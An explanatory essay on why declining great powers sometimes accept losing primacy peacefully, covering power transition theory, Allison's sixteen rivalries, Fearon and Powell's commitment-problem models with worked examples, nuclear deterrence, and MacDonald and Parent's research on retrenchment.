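# When great powers accept losing primacy without war, and whether AI would allow it

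## What losing primacy means, and how often it has led to war

Primacy is the position of the strongest state in the international system, the one most able to shape its rules. Britain held it for much of the nineteenth century, and the United States has held it since the Second World War. Some leading powers have fought long, ruinous wars against the states that were catching up with them, but Britain lost first place to the United States without a war. International relations researchers have spent some seventy years studying why the outcomes differ, and the rise of China has made the question a practical one.

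A state is in relative decline when its share of the great powers' total resources falls, even if it is still growing in absolute terms. The US economy, for example, is several times larger than it was in 1960, but its share of world output fell from around 40% in that year to 26.5% in 2024, while China's rose from 4% to 16.6%, according to *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026). A power transition is the point or period in which a rising state catches up with or overtakes a leading one. Relative decline can go on for decades without a transition.

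A leading state accepts a transition peacefully when it does not go to war to stop a rival from catching up or passing it. This definition allows for crises, arms races, trade wars and proxy wars, and the leaders concerned may have hated the result. Meanings of "peaceful change" range from the mere absence of violence to deep peace and shared prosperity (He and colleagues). Nearly all of the historical argument concerns the lower end of that range.

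### Three kinds of loss

When a rival overtakes a leading state, as the United States overtook Britain, the leading state loses rank but may keep all its territory. It could in principle attack the rival, which is also a great power. Giving up an empire means losing land and subjects, as Britain and France did after 1945 and the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe in 1989. The people leaving an empire are usually far weaker than the state that rules them, so the question is why the stronger side let go, sometimes after years of fighting, as France did in Algeria. A state can also cease to exist, as the Soviet Union did when it broke up into fifteen countries in December 1991, and the main danger then is civil war.

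One state can go through more than one of these losses. Britain fell behind the United States and gave up most of its empire decades later. The Soviet Union lost Eastern Europe and then dissolved within about two years. It had never held primacy, though, since the American economy was larger throughout the Cold War. The Soviet case is therefore good evidence on how a great power surrenders its standing, but only indirect evidence on losing first place.

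### Which measure, which date

Dating a transition requires measuring power, and there is no agreed way to do that. According to a codebook from the University of Denver's Korbel School, the two most popular measures in quantitative research are the size of the economy, usually gross domestic product (GDP), and the Composite Index of National Capability. The Correlates of War project, a long-running academic effort to collect data on wars and states, publishes the index for every country.

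For each year, the index averages a country's percentage of the world total on six items: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A country with 30% of the world's steel and 10% of everything else would score (30 + 5 × 10) / 6, or about 13.3%. The latest version, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022. Half of the items count people, so the index overstates the strength of populous countries, and steel output was a better guide to strength in 1900 than it is today.

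Whether China has overtaken the United States depends on the measure, and GDP comparisons also depend on how currencies are converted. At market exchange rates, He and colleagues put American GDP at $29.18 trillion in 2024 and Chinese GDP at $18.75 trillion. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China, they say China overtook the United States in 2017. China remains far behind in military spending, with $314 billion in 2024 against $997 billion for the United States.

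The British-American transition is just as hard to date. The United States passed Britain in GDP between 1875 and 1880, a date that Jack Levy of Rutgers University quotes in DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), *Roundtable XII-2*, a collection of reviews of a book by the political scientist Steve Chan. But the Royal Navy stayed ahead of the US Navy for another four decades, until the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave the two countries equal battle fleets. A researcher checking whether the transition led to war could therefore look around 1878 or around 1920, depending on the measure.

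### Parity and dissatisfaction

The best-known theory of these shifts is power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958) and tested with his student Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). Carsten Rauch of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt summarizes its logic in *Beyond Peace and War*. Most theories of international relations start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, but Organski started from a pyramid. The dominant power at the top designed the international order to suit itself and shares the benefits with its allies. Some states outside that circle feel cheated, but the dominant power can ignore them while they are weak. The danger comes when one of them grows strong enough to demand a different order, because those who profit from the existing one will seldom agree to a change.

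The theory therefore holds that war becomes much more likely when two conditions are met. Parity gives the challenger the opportunity, and dissatisfaction with the existing order gives it the motive. Later researchers in Organski's tradition set the threshold for parity at 80% of the dominant state's power. A satisfied challenger can pass the leader peacefully. On this view, the United States did so with Britain because it had prospered under British rules and wanted a larger share of the same arrangement.

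One weakness of power transition theory is that its proponents have not settled who starts the war, or when. Organski wrote in 1958 that the challenger attacks before it has overtaken the leading state. After looking at more cases, he and Kugler concluded that it attacks afterwards, and research from around 2000 moved the danger earlier again. Levy points out that a challenger who attacks early will probably lose, and would do better to wait. The declining state does have a reason to hurry, and may prefer a preventive war, started now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later.

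Dissatisfaction is also very hard to measure. Researchers have tried using the similarity of two states' alliances and the interest rates at which they borrow, but Levy reports no consensus on a measure. Without one, it is easy to infer satisfaction from the outcome. If one concludes that the United States was satisfied because it did not fight Britain, the peaceful transition doesn't support the theory, because a war would have counted as support too.

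### Allison's sixteen rivalries

Power transition theory was mostly a concern of specialists until Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, named a related idea Thucydides's Trap in *Destined for War* (2017). The name refers to the Greek historian who traced the war between Athens and Sparta to Athenian growth and the fear it caused in Sparta. As evidence, the *Thucydides's Trap Case File* from Allison's group at Harvard's Belfer Center lists sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war.

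The four cases that did not end in war vary widely. In the 1490s Spain, newly united and strengthened by Columbus's discoveries, challenged Portugal's lead in overseas trade and exploration. The pope drew a line dividing the new lands between them, Portugal rejected it, and in 1494 the two kingdoms moved the line west in the Treaty of Tordesillas. According to the case file, exhaustion and the memory of an earlier, inconclusive war helped prevent another, but the threat of excommunication, which would have wrecked either crown's legitimacy, mattered more. In the early twentieth century Britain made way for the United States, and it was then able to draw on American loans and supplies in the First World War. The third case is the Cold War, with the United States as the ruling power and the Soviet Union as the rising one. The fourth is Germany since the 1990s. Its recovery alarmed Margaret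 Thatcher and François Mitterrand, but it deliberately kept its armed forces small for its wealth.

The British case is the only one in which a leading state let a rival take first place in the world. The United States never had to accept losing first place in the Cold War, because the Soviet Union collapsed. Spain and Portugal divided overseas territory between them. Germany gained political influence within Europe over Britain and France, two allies that had nuclear weapons when it had none. These three cases may hold lessons about how rivals avoid war, but they offer little evidence of how a state behaves once it has lost the top position.

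### What the critics say

Allison's group claims that it did not pick cases to suit its thesis. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* describes an attempt to include every case since 1500, "the entire universe of cases". The group took its rivalries from standard histories, followed *The New Cambridge Modern History* where historians disagreed, and counted as a war any military conflict with at least 1,000 deaths a year. It concedes that it had no agreed measure of national power. New York University researchers who went back over the project found that it never gave "rising power" and "ruling power" formal, measurable definitions, and that it relied heavily on *The New Cambridge Modern History*. A list built from general histories probably includes too many wars, because historians write a great deal about wars and look for their origins, while a rise that alarmed nobody or petered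 out leaves less of a trace.

The yes-or-no outcome also counts the Cold War, with its proxy wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, the same as the friendly rise of Germany. The New York University group would have preferred to track the quality of relations between each pair of states.

A second criticism is that some cases name the wrong rivals. Allison's entry for 1914 has Germany rising against Britain. Levy answers that the Anglo-German naval race was more or less over by 1911 or 1912, and that the power Germany feared was Russia. Evidence in the case file itself supports this. People expected the Russian army to outnumber the German one three to one by 1917, and new railways were cutting Russian mobilisation from six weeks to two. If Russia was the relevant rival, Germany entered the war as the state about to be overtaken, not the rising one. The same criticism applies to Organski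 and Kugler, who counted the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as contests over a transition. As Levy and Chan both observe, none of the four countries was trying to replace Britain or remake the global order.

Some of the sixteen cases also don't involve parity. Japan's economy in 1941 was far less than 80% the size of the American one, and the Soviet economy never reached that line either. Levy adds that the list combines contests for a region, such as control of continental Europe, with contests for the lead in world trade and sea power, and that the two kinds may well follow different rules.

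The most radical objection comes from Lebow and Valentino (2009), who argue in *Lost in transition* that power transitions have more often been the result of wars than the cause. They examined the main claims of power transition theory and found little support for any of them. They report that transitions are remarkably rare, that most have been peaceful, and that few have come from one economy simply outgrowing another. They also doubt that any state has ever had the lasting control over the system that the theory gives to its dominant power. The American position in 1945 shows how a war can cause a transition. The United States then had half the world's GDP, by the case file's figure, largely because its rivals and allies were in ruins.

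Richard Ned Lebow later listed all 94 wars since 1648 with a great or rising power on each side. An article in Washington Monthly uses this list to argue again that power transitions result from wars. Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* finds that these powers fought for standing far more often than for security or material gain.

Lynch and Hoffman (2020), by contrast, conclude from a survey of recent studies that the vast majority of great power transitions since 1500 included a direct clash between great powers. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. Allison counts rivalries in which a power threatened to displace the leader, and these were often violent. Lebow and Valentino count actual changes of rank, which are far fewer. The popular version of Allison's result, that three in four transitions end in war, treats his rivalries as if they were all transitions.

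### What sixteen cases can show

If one accepts the list as it stands, twelve of the sixteen cases ended in war, or 75%. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 48% to 93%. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the cases as independent, which they are not. The Second World War is counted twice among the twelve wars, once for Germany and once for Japan. The Habsburgs appear in three cases, and their wars against France and the Ottomans were connected.

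The bigger gap is the lack of a comparison with periods when no great power was overtaking another. Without one, we can't tell whether a rising rival makes war more likely. Great powers fought often in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Organski and Kugler thought transitions were close to a necessary condition for the largest wars, but Chan lists numerous great power wars with no transition under way, and Levy agrees with him. Levy also makes the fair point that a factor can matter a lot without being necessary or sufficient. J. Patrick Rhamey, who defends power transition theory in the same roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, accepts that transitions at the very top are too rare for statistics to settle much.

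Even in a small sample, one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that war is inevitable, and the British-American case is one. Close study of single cases can also show what leaders feared, what they were offered and what they expected to lose in a war. Another option is to enlarge the sample, as Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent did by studying every great power that fell in the rankings, whether or not it had been first.

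Both cases on the list from after 1945 ended without war. If the four peaceful outcomes had fallen at random among the sixteen rivalries, the chance of the last two both being peaceful would be 4/16 × 3/15, or one in twenty. This is only suggestive, because nobody would think to draw the line at 1945 without already knowing the outcomes.

### Nuclear weapons and the next transition

The obvious change in 1945 was the atomic bomb. T. V. Paul of McGill University, with He and colleagues, argues that nuclear deterrence may make the next transition more peaceful than earlier ones. Before 1914, they argue, governments saw war as a usable tool because they wrongly believed that it would be short and that whoever attacked first would have the advantage. Nuclear weapons remove that belief. When each side has a secure second strike, meaning it could destroy an attacker's cities even after being attacked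 first, a war over first place would have no winner. Paul and his colleagues add that present-day conventional weapons also favour the defender, and that a world with two main powers tends to be steadier than one with several. They expect the powers to compete over institutions, trade and spheres of influence.

They caution that deterrence does not rule out smaller or accidental wars, including one over Taiwan. Doctrines of limited nuclear use and new dual-use technologies could weaken it. An offensive breakthrough that one power kept to itself could change the whole calculation, although they think this unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads quickly.

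Their main historical precedent is the end of the Cold War, but the Soviet Union, which gave way, had never been first. So no nuclear-armed leading state has yet been overtaken by a nuclear-armed rival. The long peace since 1945 also has possible explanations besides nuclear weapons. Historians of the Cold War mention the distance between the United States and the Soviet Union, spy planes and satellites that reduced misunderstanding, and the habits of arms control that developed after 1972. Lebow thinks war no longer serves most of the purposes for which states used to fight, above all standing. On his view, the peace depends on what leaders value and could outlast a change in weapons, whereas on Paul's it depends on both sides continuing to believe that neither could disarm the other with a first strike.

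## When a declining power prefers to fight

A government that starts a preventive war knows that it will lose lives and money, as will its rival, and that it may be defeated. If both can see roughly how the fighting would end, they could agree on that outcome now and keep what the war would have destroyed. *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), by James Fearon, then a political scientist at the University of Chicago, made this argument the starting point for most later work on the causes of war. For Fearon, the central puzzle is that wars recur despite these losses.

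Suppose a declining state and a rising one are dividing something worth 100. If they fought, the riser would win with probability 0.4, and the war would destroy a tenth of the prize. The decliner can expect 0.6 × 90 = 54 from fighting, and the riser 0.4 × 90 = 36. These add up to 90, so a peaceful division has 10 more to share, which is called the bargaining surplus. Any deal that gives the decliner between 54 and 64 leaves both states better off than war. A surplus exists whenever war destroys value, as long as the states can divide the prize and are not risk-seeking.

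Rational states may still miss such a deal because each government knows things about its own army and resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians looked down on the Japanese army, while the British, as Japan's allies, had a better idea of its strength. But Fearon also showed that war can break out even when neither side is hiding anything, if one of them can't credibly promise to respect the deal later.

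### Why the riser's promise is not enough

Suppose the riser's chance of winning a war is about to go from 0.4 to 0.7. It could offer to keep taking 40 of the 100 forever. But once it is stronger, it can expect 0.7 × 90 = 63 from a war, and it will want at least that much. No court can enforce the old bargain. The riser's present leaders may be sincere, but they can't bind their successors, who will be tempted to demand more.

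The decliner can foresee this, so it may fight now, while its chance of winning is still 0.6, even though both states would prefer a lasting deal on today's terms. In a commitment problem like this one, a deal better than war exists, but one side cannot be trusted to keep it once it grows stronger. The problem hurts the riser too, since it would avoid a war if it could bind itself to the deal. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, quoted in *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011), thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

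Not every shift in power has this effect, because the rising state, while still the weaker one, can compensate the declining state up front with a larger share. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell of the University of California, Berkeley, worked out when such compensation is not enough.

### Powell's condition

Suppose the two states divide a flow of benefits worth 1 in every period, forever. They value a benefit next period at δ times the same benefit today, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. The whole flow is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). A war permanently destroys a share d of that value and gives the rest to the winner.

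If the riser's chance of winning today is p, its expected payoff from war is R = p(1 − d)B, and the decliner's is D = (1 − p)(1 − d)B. Next period the riser's chance increases to p′, so its expected payoff from war becomes R′ = p′(1 − d)B.

Whatever the riser promises today, from next period on it will insist on at least R′, because it could get that much by fighting. Seen from today, that is worth δR′. The most the decliner can hope for from peace is therefore everything else, B − δR′. This is a generous estimate. It gives the decliner the entire flow in the current period, and afterwards every scrap that the riser would not fight for. If even this is worth less than war, no credible deal exists, so the decliner attacks when

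D > B − δR′.

Adding δR′ to both sides and subtracting D and R from both gives

δR′ − R > B − (D + R).

On the left is the improvement in the riser's war payoff from one period to the next, and on the right is the bargaining surplus. So war follows when the per-period shift in power is larger than the surplus that peace would save. Putting in the formulas for R, R′ and D turns the condition into (1 − d)(δp′ − p) > d. For very patient states, with δ close to 1, it becomes

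Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ = p′ − p is the rise in the challenger's chance of winning. If war destroys a tenth of the value, a sudden rise of just over 0.11 is enough to cause one.

Powell argued that other familiar causes of war have the same structure. If striking first brings a large military advantage, for example, a state that chooses to negotiate gives that advantage to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

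### A worked example

Suppose δ = 0.9, d = 0.1, and the riser's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The whole flow is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If they fight before the shift, the decliner's payoff is 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4 and the riser's is 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 = 3.6. These sum to 9, so avoiding war leaves a surplus of 1.

If the shift takes a single period, the riser's war payoff next period is 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, worth 5.67 today. The most the decliner can credibly get from peace is 10 − 5.67 = 4.33. This is the whole flow now, worth 1, plus 0.9 × 3.7, where 3.7 is what remains after the riser takes 6.3. The decliner gets 5.4 from fighting, so it fights. Powell's condition gives the same answer, because the riser's war payoff improves by 5.67 − 3.6 = 2.07, about twice the surplus.

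If the shift instead happens in three equal steps, from 0.4 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the decliner can take the whole flow for three periods, worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. After that it gets 3.7, which is worth 0.729 × 3.7 = 2.70 at the start. The total is 5.41, slightly more than war is worth to it. The riser accepts getting nothing for three periods because waiting for 6.3 is worth 4.59 to it at the start, while war is worth only 3.6.

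If power shifts in six steps of 0.05, the riser would not wait that long. In the second period, its chance of winning a war is 0.45 and a war would be worth 4.05 to it. It must therefore get at least 4.05 from then on, which is worth 3.645 today. The decliner can have the rest, about 6.36, so it has no reason to attack.

| Periods the shift takes | Decliner's war payoff | Decliner's best credible peace | Can peace hold? |
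| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.40 | 4.33 | No |
| 2 | 5.40 | 4.90 | No |
| 3 | 5.40 | 5.41 | Barely |
| 6 | 5.40 | 6.36 | Yes |

The "best credible peace" assumes that the riser, once strong, takes only what it could get by fighting. If the riser instead pushed the decliner down to the 2.7 that the decliner could get by fighting, the three-step total would fall to 4.68 and the decliner would attack at the outset. With six steps, the decliner would keep the peace even with this kind of riser, because it would get the whole first period and a position worth 4.95 in the next, or 5.46 in all.

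### Slow shifts that add up

In the two-period row, the riser's chance of winning goes from 0.4 to 0.55 to 0.7. Its war payoff, measured as in Powell's condition, improves by 0.86 in the first step and 0.72 in the second. Both are smaller than the surplus of 1, so neither step is large enough to cause war by itself. The decliner still fights, because its best credible peace is worth only 4.90, less than it expects from war.

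This is because the riser, instead of fighting for 4.95 in the middle period, can wait one more period and collect 6.3, which is worth 5.67 to it in the middle period. The decliner therefore has to consider the whole shift, not just the next step. Colin Krainin made the general point in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that a series of shifts, each too small to trigger war, can together cause one. Meeting Powell's condition is enough to produce war, but war can also happen when it isn't met.

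How slow the shift must be for peace to be possible also depends on how much governments care about the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shift in the example must take at least three periods. The minimum is seven periods at 0.95 and 32 at 0.99. A more patient declining power gives more weight to distant losses, so a few good years now do less to make up for them. If a period is a year, a government with a discount factor of 0.99 would need the shift to last about a generation. The four decades between the American economy overtaking Britain's and the two navies reaching parity would be long enough, but a change of the same size within a decade would be too fast.

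All of this assumes that both states know the shift is coming. If the decliner in the one-period example thinks the riser's chance might stay at 0.4, peace is possible as long as the decliner puts the probability of the shift below about 56%. Leaders considering preventive war usually act on forecasts, as German leaders did with Russia in 1914, and a forecast of a rival's strength years ahead can easily be wrong. The model does not account for leaders who are too confident in their forecasts.

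### Nuclear weapons and the cost of war

Nuclear weapons raise d, the share of value that war destroys. A higher d makes an attack less attractive to the declining power, and it also weakens the rising power's threat to fight later. The figures below keep the sudden one-period shift from 0.4 to 0.7 and change only d.

| Share destroyed by war | Decliner's war payoff | Decliner's best credible peace |
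| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 5.40 | 4.33 |
| 0.2 | 4.80 | 4.96 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 6.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 9.37 |

In this case, the declining state no longer prefers to attack once d reaches about 0.19. For patient states, the condition Δ(1 − d) > d can never hold once d is a half or more, because the riser's chance of winning can't rise by more than 1. So if a war would destroy at least half of everything the two states value, no shift in power is large or fast enough to make a preventive attack worthwhile. A nuclear exchange between two states with large arsenals would very likely destroy more than that.

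For this to work, war must be ruinous for the potential attacker at the time it is considering an attack, so the second strike has to be secure. If the decliner could destroy the riser's weapons on the ground, d would be small for the decliner, and it would be back in the first row of the table. A riser still building its arsenal is especially exposed, because war against it would do the decliner little damage now but will soon be ruinous. American officials debated attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s, before the first Chinese test in 1964, but did not do so.

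A high d also leaves the terms of peace undecided. In the bottom row, peace could be worth anywhere from almost nothing to 9.37 to the decliner, because neither side can credibly threaten a full war over any division in that range. So states with secure arsenals can still bluff, compete in brinkmanship and fight limited wars over how to divide what they have. The calculation also assumes that the arsenals stay secure. A technology that let one state disarm the other would bring d down again, and Fearon has since written about AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks) and nuclear weapons.

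A rising power can lower the value of victory in less drastic ways. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) applies the Fearon and Powell framework to trade wars. In its model, a rising power keeps a wasteful trade barrier because the barrier reduces what the declining power would gain by winning a trade war. Removing the barrier would make both economies more efficient but also invite a preventive attack on the rising power's trade.

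### Bargaining over power itself

In Powell's model, states bargain over benefits but cannot control how power shifts between them. Chadefaux objected that states can also bargain over power. A rising state that fears a preventive war could give up some of its future strength by scrapping ships, pulling troops back from a border or abandoning a weapons programme. Chadefaux let the states in his model divide military capabilities as well as territory, and proved that war then never happens between two fully informed states, however large or fast the coming shift.

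In the one-period case of the worked example, suppose the riser agreed to hold its chance of winning at 0.56 instead of 0.7. The best peace the decliner could credibly be offered would then be worth about 5.46 instead of 4.33, slightly more than it would get from war. The riser would keep about 4.54, compared with 3.6 if it were attacked, so both would sign the agreement.

History offers many examples of such bargains. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's so as not to provoke an attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. When Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria after 1769, Russia restored the balance by letting Austria take part of Poland in the partition of 1772. Chadefaux adds that most restraint probably leaves no record, because a state that expects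 trouble may choose not to build the ships or start the campaign. That is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to test.

His result depends on strong assumptions, and Chadefaux spends much of the article on what happens without them:

- **Some capabilities come in lumps.** A state either has its first nuclear weapon or it doesn't, so the riser may only be able to choose between giving up too much and too little.
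- **Wealth is both a benefit and a source of power.** China, for example, might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Fearon had shown in 1996 that bargaining can still prevent war when what the states are dividing also makes them stronger, but that result needs both sides to value the future equally. With an impatient riser and a patient decliner, the riser won't give up enough today and the decliner won't accept less.
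- **Other rivals are watching.** A state that disarms to satisfy one neighbour becomes weaker against the rest. If that loss is large enough, it may prefer to fight.
- **Leaders answer to people at home.** After Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, agreed to further naval limits in 1930, he was the target of an assassination attempt. A later government may also tear up whatever its predecessor signed.

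The second limit matters most for a change in primacy. Ships and missiles are easy to count and scrap, but a rising state's power comes mainly from its economy, which its government has every reason to keep growing. A weapons treaty can slow the shift in power, but it doesn't limit the economic growth behind it.

### Shifts that states choose, and may hide

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in arms, not from economic growth. A state deciding whether to arm will consider how its rival would respond.

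If the rival can see the programme, the threat of attack should be enough to stop it. In the one-period example, a rising power that starts building openly gets attacked and ends up with 3.6. If it holds back, it gets at least 3.6 and probably some of the surplus. Debs and Monteiro showed that peace prevails when military investment is fully transparent, because the threat of preventive war deters the shift without being carried out.

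Secrecy changes that. Suppose the two states split the surplus evenly, so that peace without any shift in power is worth 5.9 to the decliner and 4.1 to the riser. If the riser secretly finishes a programme by next period, its payoff rises to at least 6.08 and the decliner's falls to at most 3.92. Attacking now gives the decliner 5.4 whether or not the riser has a programme, so it does better to attack if it thinks the probability of a secret programme is above about 25%. At that level of suspicion, about three in four attacks would be on a state that had no programme.

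Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States attacked a far weaker state on ambiguous evidence of weapons programmes, and inspectors afterwards found no stockpiles. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective a preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch one against a target that isn't arming, because it is willing to act on weaker evidence.

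Their argument doesn't fully replace Powell's. Economic growth is hard to hide, but it is also hard to deter a government from pursuing it. The commitment problem is therefore worst when a shift in power is too valuable to give up, as with growth, or easy to conceal, as with some weapons.

### Evidence from the laboratory

These arguments are hard to test on real wars because historians can't observe how leaders judged their chances, and large shifts of power are rare. Some researchers instead run experiments in which people bargain for money. Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong tested Fearon's mechanisms this way in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) and found that players fought more often when they faced a commitment problem. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Dustin Tingley of Harvard varied how likely the game was to continue after each round. Players whose strength was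 about to change reached more wasteful outcomes when they expected the game to last longer, as the model implies for more patient players.

These results show that the logic makes sense to ordinary people who follow simple rules and know the odds, but not how often it has influenced governments, whose leaders have far more at stake and only a rough idea of the odds.

### What would keep the peace

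In the one-period example, spreading the shift over three periods would be just enough to avoid war. So would a war that destroyed a fifth of the value instead of a tenth, or a cap on the riser's strength. Governments have much more control over some of these than others. They can agree to slow an arms build-up, but they don't set the pace of economic growth by treaty. How much a war destroys depends mostly on technology, and secure second-strike nuclear forces have raised that amount more than any diplomatic effort could.

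When states can see each other's capabilities, a declining power can deter a build-up before it is complete, and a state that isn't arming avoids an attack based on suspicion. But visibility alone can't solve the commitment problem, because a declining power that clearly sees a shift in power coming may attack for that reason.

That leaves enforceable transfers, meaning concessions that the riser can't quickly take back. Territory and scrapped ships qualify, at least for some years, but a promise of good behaviour does not. Chadefaux's most interesting case is the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries created in 1951. It put the industries most needed for war under a joint High Authority that could monitor them and impose fines. The High Authority had no army to force West Germany to comply. But a government that wanted to rearm in secret would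 first have had to break detailed rules in full view, which would have given France time to respond. West Germany could still grow richer under the arrangement. Such an arrangement can be breakable, as long as breaking it takes longer than responding to the breach.

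## Why most declining great powers cut their commitments

A declining power can retrench by deliberately cutting its military spending, foreign commitments or ambitions to match its reduced means. It can do this without attacking anyone or signing a treaty that binds its rival. It might shrink its army, close distant bases, ask an ally to defend a region or settle a quarrel that is no longer worth a war. Since 2011, the political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent have argued that declining great powers usually retrench, and that those that do fare better than those that don't.

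### What a state cuts and what it gains

Governments tend to start at home by cutting military budgets, reorganising their forces and moving money into productive investment. Abroad, they can bring troops back, calm disputes that might turn into wars, hand duties to allies and reinforce a few key positions. Ma Xiangbo (马相伯, 2020), in *衰落大国战略收缩的机理*, a Chinese-language review of MacDonald and Parent's book, explains why the domestic measures come first. A government controls its own budget, but the success of a withdrawal abroad depends on how other states react, and the government may have to give up something it values. A state in mild decline can therefore often stop at domestic cuts, while one declining quickly needs both.

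Declining great powers cut their commitments to stay solvent. A state that promises to defend more than it can afford leaves rivals free to test the promises it is least able to keep. In *The Wisdom of Retrenchment*, Parent and MacDonald (2011) applied this reasoning to the United States. They argued that a smaller presence abroad would leave fewer places where American forces might clash with a rival by accident, push allies to spend more on their own defence and free money for the economy at home. They thought US forces in Europe could safely fall by 40 to 50 percent. They also wrote that great powers no longer had much reason to seize territory, a judgement that Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and invasion of Ukraine in 2022 have seriously undermined.

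Retrenchment is only one way to handle decline. In *Grand Strategies of Declining Powers*, MacDonald and Parent (2021) also discuss expansion, bluffing, appeasement and "binding" (roughly, tying other states into shared arrangements). The preventive wars described in the previous section are an extreme form of expansion.

### Why realists expected war instead

Realists explain state behavior mainly by anarchy and the distribution of power. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the realist Robert Gilpin argued that economies grow at different speeds, so every leading state eventually declines relative to others. If the leading state and its challenger can't adjust peacefully, a great war settles which is stronger, according to E-International Relations' summary of the argument. A declining state could instead cut its commitments, but Gilpin thought this dangerous because a visible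 retreat may unsettle allies and encourage rivals.

Other pessimists argued that generals, arms manufacturers and colonial officials all benefit from existing commitments and can block cuts, so a government might fail to retrench even when it sees the need.

MacDonald and Parent answered both groups. War is expensive and its outcome uncertain, so it is an odd choice for a state running short of resources. A weakening state also can't protect its reputation by clinging to every promise, because rivals can see that it no longer has the means to keep them all. Domestic opponents of cuts often have interests too scattered to sustain a campaign. Parent and MacDonald cite the United States, where three successive administrations closed 100 military bases despite opposition in Congress, saving $57 billion.

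### Eighteen declines since 1870

In *Graceful Decline*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) ranked the great powers by GDP from 1870 onwards to find out what declining powers had done. They counted a state as being in acute relative decline when it lost a place in the ranking and did not regain it for at least five years, which gave them eighteen cases.

*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, MacDonald and Parent's Belfer Center summary of their results, reports that declining great powers retrenched in eleven to fifteen of eighteen cases, or 61 to 83 percent. The figure is a range because some cases are hard to classify. War broke out close to the change in rank in one to four cases. States that declined faster made deeper cuts and combined more kinds of cuts. Democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to retrench. MacDonald and Parent concluded that earlier researchers had exaggerated the power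 of voters, bureaucracies and interest groups to prevent retrenchment.

They also compared the behaviour of declining and other great powers over five years.

| Over five years | Great powers in decline | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in military personnel | −0.8% | +2.1% (not in decline) |
| Change in military spending | +2.2% | +8.4% (not in decline) |
| New alliance agreements | 3.6 (large declines only) | 1.75 (average great power) |

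The typical declining power's military budget still grew, only more slowly, although the summary describes these states as cutting their budgets. Personnel fell only slightly. "Retrenchment" in these data therefore often means restraint, and most of these states did not make a general withdrawal. The difference in conflict was more striking, with declining states 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state and 25 percent less likely to be involved in one.

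Allison's list of sixteen rivalries has no such comparison with other great powers. War is also far more common in his list than in MacDonald and Parent's cases, partly because they included any great power that fell in rank, even from fourth to fifth.

### Does retrenchment help a state recover?

Counting generously, fifteen declining great powers retrenched, and six of them later regained their old rank. None of the three that did not retrench regained theirs. Parent and MacDonald identify these as France in the 1880s, Germany in the 1930s and Japan in the 1990s.

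The failure of all three non-retrenchers to recover is weaker evidence for retrenchment than it looks. If retrenchment had no effect and the six recoveries fell at random among the eighteen states, there would still be about a 27 percent chance (12/18 × 11/17 × 10/16) that none of the three recovered. The three also have little in common. Germany rearmed and started a world war, while Japan stagnated under American military protection. On the strict count of eleven retrenchers, the other group grows to seven, and the result depends on whether the four doubtful cases recovered.

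Recovery may also make retrenchment look effective when the decline was slight, because two economies of nearly equal size can swap places and swap back without any change of strategy. The data do support the more modest claim that states which cut back seldom suffered an attack or a collapse as a result within a few years.

### The book and its hardest cases

MacDonald and Parent's book *Twilight of the Titans* (2018) revised the list to sixteen declines and measured the depth of each by how far the state's share of all great-power GDP fell in the five years after the change of rank. A fall of less than two percentage points was small, two to four was medium, and more than four was large. A state whose share fell from 20 to 17 percent over those five years would be in medium decline.

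The book examines six of the sixteen cases in detail. Britain's declines from 1872 and 1908 were small, Russia's from 1888 and France's from 1893 were medium, and Russia's from 1903 and France's from 1925 were large. In both British cases the two main parties agreed on the need to economise and followed much the same policies in office, which counts against the idea that domestic quarrels prevent retrenchment. In the medium cases, governments made cuts at home and then adjusted abroad. Russia did better with its diplomacy and France with its reforms.

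Large declines fit the theory least well. According to Ma, Russia after 1903 refused deep and lasting reform at home, and France after 1925 could not build alliances strong enough to contain a reviving Germany. Both retrenched less than the theory predicts. States in steep decline may therefore have the greatest need to retrench but the fewest means to do it, because reform takes time and allies have less reason to join them.

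Four circumstances also matter, as MacDonald and Parent (2024), in *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East*, explain. Retreat is easier when:

- capable allies can take over;
- leaving one region does not weaken the state's position in others;
- defence has the advantage over attack, so rivals can't easily seize what the state gives up;
- the state ranks low among the great powers, and so has less room for delay.

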